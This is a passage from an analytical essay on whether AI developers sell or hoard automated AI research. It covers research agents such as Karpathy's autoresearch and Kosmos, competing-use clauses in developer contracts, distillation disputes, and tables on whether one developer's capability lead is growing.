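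Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers, and some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases probably don't explain the rejections, because the agents' own reviewers also rejected the drafts. The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The team plans to test newer ones, including Claude Opus 5. They could not use Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its help with frontier AI research.

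The test also provides little evidence about agents that work under an expert's direction. A good researcher could have told the alarm agent to use real data on the first day and to try a seventh idea on the second. Frontier developers employ hundreds of people who can give such advice, so the same rented agent is worth more to them than to a firm that hopes to buy research it can't do itself.

### What one person can run

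Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Much of that development may consist of improving a known score, and an individual can now run an automated loop at home to do that kind of work.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, published a free program called autoresearch in March 2026. Karpathy (2026) describes an agent that changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the result is better. It then starts again. The user writes instructions in a plain text file and doesn't edit the code. The training program is 630 lines long and runs on a single GPU.

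Karpathy let an agent work for about two days, and it ran around 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, according to *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026). Applied together to a larger model, the changes cut training time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). This is the time a machine with eight top-end Nvidia GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on an average of 22 tests. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for inspiration in a related project. The agent tried changes to the model's design as well as its settings, and the time fell to 1.65 hours, Karpathy wrote on Hacker News.

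The two rounds together saved 18%. According to the project's records on Mintlify, Karpathy had cut the time by 9% in one week, from 3.04 to 2.76 hours, before he published the loop. Each round of automated work therefore saved about as much as one good week of an expert's work, although the expert had a slight advantage because early savings are usually easier to find. At $24 an hour for the machine, the agent's changes save about $9 per training run. If they carried over in full to a model that costs $1 billion to train, they would save about $180 million.

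Improvements found on small models might not carry over to large ones. METR (2026) examined a similar public contest in which 36 contributors cut the training time of another small model from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years. METR warns that what matters in training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion. Karpathy expects frontier developers to have groups of agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. An individual can afford the first step, but the later ones require a frontier developer's computing power.

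Critics told Karpathy that he had largely rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically tuning AI systems. He replied that an agent that reads, writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments is far more powerful. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Karpathy's own task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They gave each method 24 hours of GPU time and ran it three times. The classical methods could adjust 14 settings, such as the number of layers and the speed of learning, while the agent could rewrite the code. They also built a hybrid, in which a classical method keeps track of the search and a language model makes 30% of the proposals.

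The scores measure how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better. All methods started from about 0.991.

| Method | Language model | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Classical search (TPE) | none | 0.9768 |
| Classical search (CMA-ES) | none | 0.9785 |
| Agent that edits the code | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9814 |
| Agent that edits the code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
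| Hybrid | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.9766 |
| Hybrid | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The agent with Opus 4.6 effectively tied the best classical method. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it still falls short, but the gap is only 0.0002, and the agent's three runs varied by more than ten times that much. A tie is unimpressive for the agent, since the classical method needs no language model.

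The hybrid with the tiny Qwen model did as well as the agent with Opus 4.6. Qwen3.5 is an open-weights model, so anyone with a suitable GPU can run this hybrid without a frontier developer's permission. The hybrid also illustrates Drexler's division claim, because a specialised search method and a general model did better together than either did alone. However, the task is narrow and has a score that takes five minutes to compute, while most of what the agents got wrong in the shadow evaluations has no such score.

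Karpathy himself joined Anthropic in May 2026, as Fortune (2026) mentions. His program remains free for others to use.

### Packaged research agents

A packaged research agent takes a goal and returns a finished report, so the buyer doesn't have to assemble the tools or supervise each step. Most of the agents on sale are for biology, chemistry and related sciences.

Kosmos, from the start-up Edison Scientific, is one of the most ambitious automated research services. A scientist supplies a dataset and an open-ended objective. Kosmos then works in cycles, assigning up to ten tasks in each to agents that analyse data or search the literature, according to a profile by Scripps AI Enablement. It records their findings in a shared model of the problem, which guides the next cycle. A run can last 12 hours and 20 cycles. The demonstrations covered metabolism, materials, neuroscience and genetics.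 Customers can use Kosmos only on Edison's platform.

Edison Scientific charged $200 a run at the launch in late 2025, which it described as a heavy discount, and gave academics some free use. A later subscription cost $200 a month for 650 credits. If a run still took 200 credits, as it did at the launch, it would cost a subscriber about $62.

Digital Watch's *AI Scientist Kosmos links every conclusion to code and citations* reports that early users estimated a Kosmos run replaces roughly six months of human work. Such estimates are easy to inflate, because a scientist wouldn't have read all 1,500 papers that Kosmos can go through in a run. Edison Scientific itself says experts agree with more than 75% of the system's data analyses. Up to a quarter could then be wrong, and a customer who doesn't know which ones has to check them all. Outside researchers evaluated Kosmos in *When AI Does Science*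 (2025), but on problems in radiation biology, so their work can't show whether it would be good at AI research.

Edison also uses Kosmos for its own benefit. In June 2026 it announced a partnership to create new biotechnology companies using the system (Edison Scientific, 2026). A drug company that buys runs of Kosmos may therefore end up competing with its supplier. Edison evidently thinks it can do both, which is some evidence that a company can sell research automation while also using it. But drug discovery is a broad field in which a customer studying one disease competes little with a supplier studying another, while frontier developers compete much more directly.

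Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, has a similar purpose. Several agents built on Gemini propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, and scientists then test the best ones in the laboratory. Google at first offered it only to selected testers, and its early demonstrations were biomedical. According to AWS, Amazon sells computer-based biology experiments through monthly plans and bills laboratory testing separately. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* advertises an app called Claude Science for analysing data and searching databases, and offers free standard seats to up to 10,000 scientists.

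Products that do AI research are much rarer. Sakana's AI Scientist is free code, and Google's AlphaEvolve improves programs that customers can score automatically. Zochi, an agent from the start-up Intology, produced a paper about language models that a major conference accepted in 2025, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Buyers can also get individual parts of the research process. For example, refine.ink, one of the reviewing tools in the shadow evaluations, reviews a draft automatically for about $60. It was the strongest reviewer the agents had, but only one of the two agents used it.

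This imbalance may exist because AI researchers can program, so they can direct a general coding agent themselves, whereas many biologists will pay someone else to assemble a system for them. The shortage of packaged products for automating AI research is therefore weaker evidence of hoarding than it first appears.

### The research agent at $20,000 a month

OpenAI once seemed ready to sell something much closer to the popular reading of Drexler. In March 2025, *The Information* reported that the company planned to offer agents at three prices, which The Decoder summarises as $2,000 a month for an office-work agent, $10,000 for a software developer, and $20,000 for a PhD-level research assistant. OpenAI told some investors that agents could eventually bring in 20 to 25% of its revenue, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents*.

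It is unclear what became of the plan. The automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 fits the description of the most expensive agent fairly well, but OpenAI presented it as a milestone in its own research, not as a priced product. OpenAI may have dropped the fixed prices because charging by use made them unnecessary. At the prices outside customers pay, the median OpenAI researcher uses about $12,500 worth of agents a month, and the heaviest users, the top tenth, each use more than $145,000 worth. Customers who want to spend $20,000 a month on research agents can already do so through ordinary usage fees.

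However, they would get somewhat less than the report promised. A price of $20,000 a month suggests a research assistant that can take over a project, but the shadow evaluations indicate that a buyer in mid-2026 got one that could do engineering work tirelessly and still needed supervision.

### Training as a service

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells a service called Tinker to researchers who have good ideas and data but don't want to manage a cluster of GPUs. Tinker launched in October 2025 and opened to everyone that December.

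Customers of Thinking Machines' service write an ordinary Python script on their own computer. They choose the data, the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) and the training loop, which sets what happens at each step. According to VentureBeat, the service offers a few basic commands, such as one that runs the model on some examples and works out how to adjust it, and another that generates text. Thinking Machines runs these commands on its own machines, schedules the work and recovers from hardware failures, according to The Decoder. The service can also save the model at intervals, so customers don't have to start again after an error (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

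Tinker trains models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, almost 16.8 million in all. LoRA can represent the change to this table as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original. Several customers can then share one copy of the large model, each with their own small addition, which makes the service cheaper. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, customers pay per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

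Tinker is perhaps closer in form to what Drexler described than anything else on sale. It performs a bounded task for a client, which may be another program, without information about the client's goal. A coding agent from another company could write the Tinker scripts, read the results and plan the next run, so the two services together would do most of a research cycle.

Tinker automates the operation of machines but leaves the research to the customer. It adapts models that other companies have trained and published, including large ones from Alibaba. Its customers depend on it less because they could take the same base model to another provider. This kind of adaptation, which changes under 1% as many numbers as the model contains, can specialise a model, but no one has used it to build a new frontier model from scratch.

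### Sellers whose customers are frontier developers

A training environment might give a model a slow training program and an hour to work on it, then reward the model according to how much faster the program runs. Frontier developers need huge numbers of these tasks, and companies such as Mechanize build them for sale. Others, including Surge AI and Mercor, recruit specialists to write difficult questions, demonstrate good answers and grade what models produce. Some suppliers also sell evaluations, which use similar tasks to measure a model rather than train it.

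Frontier developers are the main buyers because they gain most from a small improvement. Suppose a set of environments improves a model enough to raise its developer's revenue by 0.1%. That is worth $10 million a year to a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but $10,000 to one with $10 million. A supplier that spends $500,000 building the set can sell it profitably to the first developer but not to the second.

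These companies do sell work that advances frontier models, so it would be wrong to claim that such research is never sold. But outside firms are selling parts of the research process to frontier developers, which is the reverse of what the popular reading suggests. The developers combine those parts with their own models, data and computing power. Human experts still do much of the work, so only some of what is sold is automated research. The suppliers may also lose their position if developers' staff can produce a thousand environments with internal tools, as the participant in the CSET workshop did.

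The most valuable missing product is a grader for open-ended research. If a program could reliably distinguish good papers from bad ones, developers could use it to train models in the judgement the agents lacked. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the automated reviewers, which kept rejecting the agents' weak drafts. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The reviewers would also have to be tested on good papers to find out whether they can recognise good research.

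## Limits on using purchased AI for AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their coding agents to build competing AI. These terms matter to the claim that developers would sell automated AI research, because a customer could use a rented agent for many kinds of research but not to build AI that competes with the seller's.

### What the three contracts forbid

The 1 May 2025 version of OpenAI's business contract prohibits customers from using "Output" to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. Output means whatever the service produces in response to a customer's input, including code. The restriction applies even though the customer owns the output.

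OpenAI makes two exceptions. Customers may develop models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell them, and they may fine-tune the models that OpenAI offers for fine-tuning. Under the first exception, a shop could train a model to sort its own email into orders and complaints, but it couldn't sell the model to other shops.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using the service to build a competing product or service, including by training competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. The restriction also covers products that aren't models. Because it applies to use of the service itself, Anthropic wouldn't have to trace any particular output into the rival product. Customers also may not help anyone else do what the clause forbids.

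Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) contains an equivalent ban on using the services to develop models that compete with them. Google's earlier *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) banned using the services to develop any machine learning models, not just competing ones.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | Developing competing AI models with the output | Building a competing product or service, including by training competing models | Developing models that compete with the services |
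| Treatment of outputs | The ban names them | The ban doesn't name them, but Anthropic applies it to them | The ban doesn't name them, but customers may not train on answers drawn from Google Search |
| Customers bound | Businesses and developers, including their own users | Businesses and developers | Developers who use the Gemini API or Google AI Studio |
| Exceptions | Classifiers for private use; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models | Uses that Anthropic approves | None in the clause |

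Other customers face similar bans. OpenAI forbids individual users to develop competing models with its output, and Anthropic includes its clause in its terms for schools. In an older set of terms, Anthropic also applied the clause to customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, so a rival couldn't avoid it by buying from Amazon. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Google's general terms of service prohibit training machine learning models on its AI-generated content. Google sells AlphaEvolve through Google Cloud, and the Gemini API terms do not govern direct use of Google Cloud, so any restrictions on that tool would be in other terms.

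### A start-up that rents an agent

Suppose a start-up rents a coding agent to help train its own language model. The agent writes the training program, repairs failed runs and suggests settings. The start-up has licensed its training data from publishers, so the data includes none of the agent's text.

If the start-up plans to sell a general chatbot, it would almost certainly breach all three contracts, even if it kept the agent's text out of the training data. The training program is itself output, and the start-up would be using it to develop a competing model. Under Anthropic's and Google's wording, using the agent for that purpose is enough for a breach.

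The answer is less clear if the start-up wants to sell insurers a model that sorts claims by type. OpenAI's exception doesn't apply to a classifier it sells, so the start-up would have to argue that its model doesn't compete with OpenAI's products, and make the same argument for Google's. But general models can sort insurance claims too, and on a literal reading of the terms, almost any language model on the market competes with general models at some task.

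Anthropic seems to read its own clause more narrowly. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, its help page for customers, permits training tools that categorise content, summarise text or detect anomalies, although Claude can do all of these. It prohibits training general chatbots and models for open-ended text generation, among other uses. Other parts of the page are confusing. One sentence requires written permission for training any AI model, while a later one allows customers to train models that don't compete. The page also prohibits using outputs as training targets, yet a common way to train a classifier is to have a general model label thousands of examples and use the labels as targets. A cautious start-up would ask for written permission.

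The start-up could instead use the agent to study training methods on small test models, then publish what it learns. The three clauses do not forbid AI research itself, and a small experimental model hardly competes with Claude or Gemini. But the clauses do interrupt the recursive improvement that Drexler described, because a customer may use a rented agent to discover a better training method, but not to build a better agent that competes with the rented one. OpenAI's exception for fine-tuning allows some improvement, but only of models that OpenAI still controls.

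### What a breach would cost

The most immediate risk for the start-up is losing access to the agent. Anthropic may suspend a customer whom it reasonably believes to be breaking the clause, and it may end any customer's contract on thirty days' notice without giving a reason. OpenAI can also suspend a customer for a breach, but it can generally end the contract early only if the breach is serious and the customer has failed to fix it within thirty days.

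The financial penalty may be modest. Suppose the start-up paid $200,000 for the agent over the past year. Anthropic's terms cap damages between the two companies at that year's fees and exclude lost profits. OpenAI can claim lost profits when a customer breaks its competing-use clause, but the total is still capped at a year's payments unless the customer was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. A start-up that knowingly ignored the ban might therefore owe OpenAI much more than $200,000. Both developers can also ask for an order stopping the forbidden use, which could be more serious for the start-up than either sum.

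### Customers who lost access

Developers have also withdrawn access because of who owned a customer or was about to buy it. Windsurf sold a coding tool that let programmers choose among models from several developers. In early June 2025, amid press reports that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company, Windsurf said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf said it had wanted to keep paying for the full capacity.

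Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, answered that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers. His explanation combines hoarding AI from a rival with rationing scarce computing power. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf, which then regained access to Claude. Anthropic's shortage is unlikely to have ended in those few weeks, so OpenAI's planned purchase probably mattered more, either because OpenAI was a rival or because the purchase suggested that Windsurf wouldn't remain a customer for long.

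Around the start of August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic told *Wired* that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard in the industry and called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

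Both accounts could be true, because one group at OpenAI may have been testing Claude while another was using it to write code. Anthropic treated evaluating its model differently from using it to help build a competitor, and offered to keep access open for evaluation. This is the clearest known case of a frontier developer refusing to sell research help to a rival. The refusal probably did OpenAI little harm because OpenAI had its own coding agents, but a smaller laboratory without them would have lost more.

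OpenAI later took a similar step with Cursor, another coding tool that offers several developers' models. SpaceX, whose AI business trains the Grok models, had bought Cursor. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. That gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare, compared with Windsurf's few days.

A change of owner does not breach OpenAI's standard contract of May 2025, and a customer can transfer the contract to a company that buys its business. But OpenAI can decline to renew a contract with thirty days' notice. Cursor's agreement may be different, as large customers often negotiate their terms. In any case, a firm that depends on another company's model may lose access if it is sold to a buyer that company objects to, even if the firm never trains a competing model.

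### Training on a rival's answers

Developers complain most about distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. A laboratory might send a strong model a million programming problems, collect its solutions and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model can gain some of the same skills for much less than the original developer spent, even though the laboratory doesn't obtain the strong model's weights.

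In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weights models, had distilled OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence. Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces.

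Outsiders can't check this attribution without Anthropic's records, and Anthropic has an interest in portraying its competitors as copyists. Detection is probably difficult because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to recognise that thousands of accounts were acting together. According to Anthropic, the accused companies also gained access without permission, as it did not sell Claude in China.

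Distillation could affect who can automate research, although it differs from renting an agent to do research. A laboratory that successfully copies an agent's research skills no longer needs the seller's permission to use them, and neither does anyone else if the laboratory publishes the weights.

Anthropic gives two reasons for restricting training on Claude's outputs. One is that the new models may lack Claude's safeguards and Anthropic can't monitor their use. The other is that customers would be using its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. Safety alone doesn't explain the policy well, because the rule depends on whether a model competes with Anthropic's. But most of the permitted tools are narrow, and a system that sorts reviews is less dangerous than one that writes anything on request. The safety and commercial reasons therefore support restricting much the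 same models.

### Limits on the capability itself

A competing-use clause depends on customers complying with it. A developer can also restrict a dangerous ability directly, by making the model refuse certain requests or by choosing who can use the model. Anthropic restricted access to cyber abilities in this second way when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

Anthropic has also limited Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test that model. A clause about competition probably wouldn't have affected them, because they wanted to measure how well agents do research, not sell a competing model, but a limit on the capability did. Anthropic could defend such a limit on safety grounds, since it takes the risks of rapid, automated AI progress seriously. But its own staff get a great deal of help with AI research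 from Claude, and whatever the motive for the limit, outsiders can't buy all of that help.

The idea that some AI services would be open only to a few people is older than these products. In the 2019 discussion of Shah's summary, one participant expected senior decision-makers to restrict the most powerful planning services, based on section 27.7 of Drexler's report. Drexler argues there that senior decision-makers will probably keep their authority over strategy rather than hand it to AI systems, but he doesn't discuss whether they would let others use the same systems. The services in that section also give strategic advice rather than carry out AI research. Even so, the participant's reading shows that someone could accept Drexler's model without expecting the most powerful services to be sold openly.

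### Whether the clauses keep rivals out

If a competing-use clause works, a developer can sell its AI widely and still prevent rivals from using it for AI research. The number of customers would then be a poor measure of how freely the developer sells research automation.

The clause works only if the developer can tell what its customers are doing. An agent that writes one training program makes far fewer requests than large-scale distillation does, and the program may look much the same whether it will train a rival to ChatGPT or a model that sorts email. The use that matters most for automated research is therefore among the hardest to detect. Developers have also limited how they use customers' data. Google keeps logs of paid customers' requests only to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and to meet legal requirements. Its terms list the ban on competing models separately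 from that policy, so the logs may be of little use for enforcing the ban.

The legal force of the clauses is also open to dispute. Developers can't easily rely on copyright, because a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. They have to rely on contracts, which generally bind only the people who accept them. If a customer publishes software that Claude wrote and a stranger later trains a model on it, the stranger may never have agreed to the terms. Anthropic's ban on helping others might apply to a customer who deliberately passed outputs to a rival laboratory, but it is unlikely to cover ordinary publication. Critics add that the developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't by itself release a customer from a contract.

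The meaning of "compete" may stay unclear for years. OpenAI and Anthropic send most contract disputes to private arbitration, so courts will have few chances to decide whether, for example, a model that sorts insurance claims competes with a general-purpose model. This uncertainty probably deters established companies more than small start-ups. Established companies have lawyers and reputations to protect, so they may avoid uses that the developer would have permitted, while small start-ups may never read the clause.

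Buyers who lose access to one model can often switch to another. While Windsurf lacked direct access to Claude, it could still offer its users models from other developers. Switching is less useful to a laboratory that wants to build a rival general model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid using their models for that.

A laboratory can avoid these limits more fully by running an open-weights agent under a permissive licence, which lets it build whatever it likes, including a rival general model. However, that agent may be less capable than the best one for rent. The difference may not matter much for tuning a small model, as Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest, but it probably matters more for open-ended research, where even the rented agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell short.

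## Whether one developer pulls ahead of the rest

Drexler warned that a leading developer could use its private tools to speed up its research, use that research to improve the tools, and keep widening its lead. Several developers have now used AI heavily in their own research, so there is some evidence on whether this is happening.

### What a growing lead requires

A lead can keep growing in this way only if each improvement makes later ones easier, rivals copy the leader's advances more slowly than it makes new ones, and the leader has enough computing power to test the ideas its tools generate.

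A hypothetical example shows how these conditions interact. Developer B improves by 10 points a year on a capability scale. Developer A starts 4 points ahead, and each point of its lead adds half a point to its yearly progress, because better models make better research tools. A gains 12 points in the first year and 13 in the second. The table gives A's lead in four versions of this example.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
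|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B copies nothing | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 20.3 |
| B copies nothing, but a shortage of chips limits A to 13 points a year | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| B recovers 30% of the lead each year by imitation | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| B recovers 60% of the lead each year by imitation | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

A always does research faster than B, but in the last row its lead shrinks because imitation removes 60% of the lead each year and A's tools add only 50%. With a shortage of chips, the lead still grows but stops accelerating.

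A developer that is behind can imitate the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff, studying its products or training on its models' answers. All of these except hiring get harder if the leader publishes little and keeps its best model in-house. Keeping the model in-house can therefore help the lead grow, even if the leader would have found few buyers for the model's services.

### When improvements compound

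Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a formula for whether the effects of an improvement grow or fade over successive generations of AI. It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an extra unit of AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose an extra unit could raise productivity by 30%, half of the gain survives, and research gets 20% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 30/20 = 0.75, so the effect fades. If the whole gain survived, R would be 1.5 and the effect would grow.

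A developer can make fast progress without R being above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, buying more chips speeds a developer up whether its gains compound or fade. Gains that do compound may look like ordinary progress at first. The time between generations also limits how fast they compound. If R is 1.5 and six months pass between an improvement and its return in a new system, an advantage takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the developer does. Compounding can also stop when the remaining discoveries in a line of research become too hard.

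Burtsev also considers developers that learn from each other. In a simplified example, each of two developers retains 70% of an improvement's effect from one round to the next, and another 40% reaches its rival. Either developer's gains would fade if it worked alone. But if one makes an improvement worth 10, it has 7 after one round and its rival has 4, and after two rounds they have 6.5 and 5.6. Their total grows by 10% a round, while the difference between them falls from 10 to 3 to 0.9.

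AI research as a whole could therefore speed itself up without any one developer pulling ahead, if enough of each advance reaches the other developers. Drexler calls something close to this recursive improvement "in distributed systems".

### Whether AI's help is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI now helps research enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score (150 for GPT-5).

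Based on the past relation between scores and computing power, a model gains one point when its developer's methods become about 15% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and efficiency have both tripled each year, so 15% more effort eventually brings 15% more efficiency. Each one-point gain must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% to produce the next one.

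Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain in output at 9% per point. They spread the fourfold increase that Anthropic's researchers reported with Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be strengthening.

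They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain smaller, but an average over more than a year could also hide a larger recent gain. As evidence that AI's role is growing, they cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share may have been tiny at the start, so its growth doesn't show how large it is now.

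The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast efficiency improves, including 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models and tenfold a year for the whole development process. Putting these into their formula, with the growth in research effort unchanged, gives thresholds of about 18% and 7%. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of the data, but using the tenfold estimate would reverse it, because the estimated gain of 9% is above the 7% threshold.

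Even if the gain passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. AI probably helps most with improvements that a computer can check with little computation, such as making a program run faster, and some of these have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Researchers also disagree about how far extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

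Cunningham and colleagues describe another feedback loop, in which revenue from better models pays for chips and data that lead to still better models. They point out that this already happens within individual companies. A developer could therefore pull ahead by selling more than its rivals, without hoarding anything. If it sold ordinary AI services but kept its best research tools to itself, the two loops could reinforce each other.

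### Signs of acceleration

Epoch AI has found that AI capabilities began improving faster around 2024, and notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. A new training method is enough to explain such a change, so the faster improvement isn't good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

More recent measurements conflict. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had started a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent results showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI, though AI could still have produced a smaller speed-up, such as 50%.

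### Changes at the top

If one developer were pulling away, it should become harder for others to overtake it. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead after GPT-4's, at a little over three months.

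These figures count models, so they exaggerate the turnover among companies. In Epoch AI's table, seven models held the lead in succession from August 2025 to early June 2026, and OpenAI made six of them. The other was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led for about three weeks.

The size of OpenAI's lead is a better test of whether it was pulling away. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare OpenAI's best model with the best from any other developer.

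| Date | OpenAI's best model | Best model from another developer | OpenAI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Grok 4, 147.1 | 2.9 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.4 | 1.3 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.6 | 2.4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Claude Opus 4.7, 156.3 | 5.0 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 | 0.3 |

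OpenAI's lead widened in the spring and almost disappeared in June. Each company seems to gain ground briefly when it releases a new model, with no sign that being ahead helps a company extend its lead.

The scores are too imprecise to show who was ahead on any given date. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, and Fable 5's is almost the same. When Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani reported that it led by one point, but the table above puts it slightly behind. In another Epoch AI table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores high enough to have led for two weeks in early 2026. Small revisions can change the order, but all of these leads remain small.

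### How far open-weights models trail

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weights models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points. From January to May 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening. The scores are imprecise, so one extra month is weak evidence of a trend.

The lag also depends on how one measures it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and compared each open model with the first closed model that had scored at least as well. By this method, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, whose score it matched in June 2026. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model had by then reached 60. On Epoch AI's scores, GLM-5.2 reached a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier.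 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

The lag may be smaller for the coding involved in AI research. Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, predicts that open models will stay close behind in coding, because developers can train them on public code and check their answers automatically. But it expects closed models to keep making more valuable kinds of work possible. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., August 2026) judged that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

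A steady lag of a few months suggests that rivals have so far copied the leaders roughly as fast as the leaders have improved. This might not continue if the leaders stopped selling their best models, because rivals can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use.

### What public scores can miss

Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Its table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematicians, dated May 2026, without a score. A developer could therefore be well ahead in private while the public ranking showed a close race.

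The index also measures general ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI training from the broader skills useful across the economy, and show that the narrow skills could accelerate alone. A laboratory with exceptional research tools might then sell models that looked ordinary on most tests. A model's score also doesn't reflect how many copies its developer can run. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival would do research much faster, even if their models were equally good.

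Outsiders can't measure the gap between internal and public models, but Anthropic's releases allow a rough estimate. In March 2026, when its researchers were using Mythos Preview, the best Claude model on sale scored 155.6. Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June. If Mythos Preview was already about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic's staff had a model about 5 points better than its customers could get, and 3 points better than anything OpenAI was selling. For a few weeks, OpenAI could have ranked first publicly while Anthropic had the better model in-house. OpenAI presumably had unreleased models too.

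Despite that private advantage, Fable 5 was roughly tied when it went on sale with a model that OpenAI had released almost seven weeks earlier. This is some evidence that Anthropic was not rapidly pulling ahead up to June 2026, although the company may have kept better tools for itself.

Fist and colleagues worry that automating research inside a leading company could widen the gap between its internal models and those available to the public. Longer delays between internal use and release would be a better warning sign than public scores, but only if developers disclosed when their researchers started using each model.

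### One leader, a few, or many

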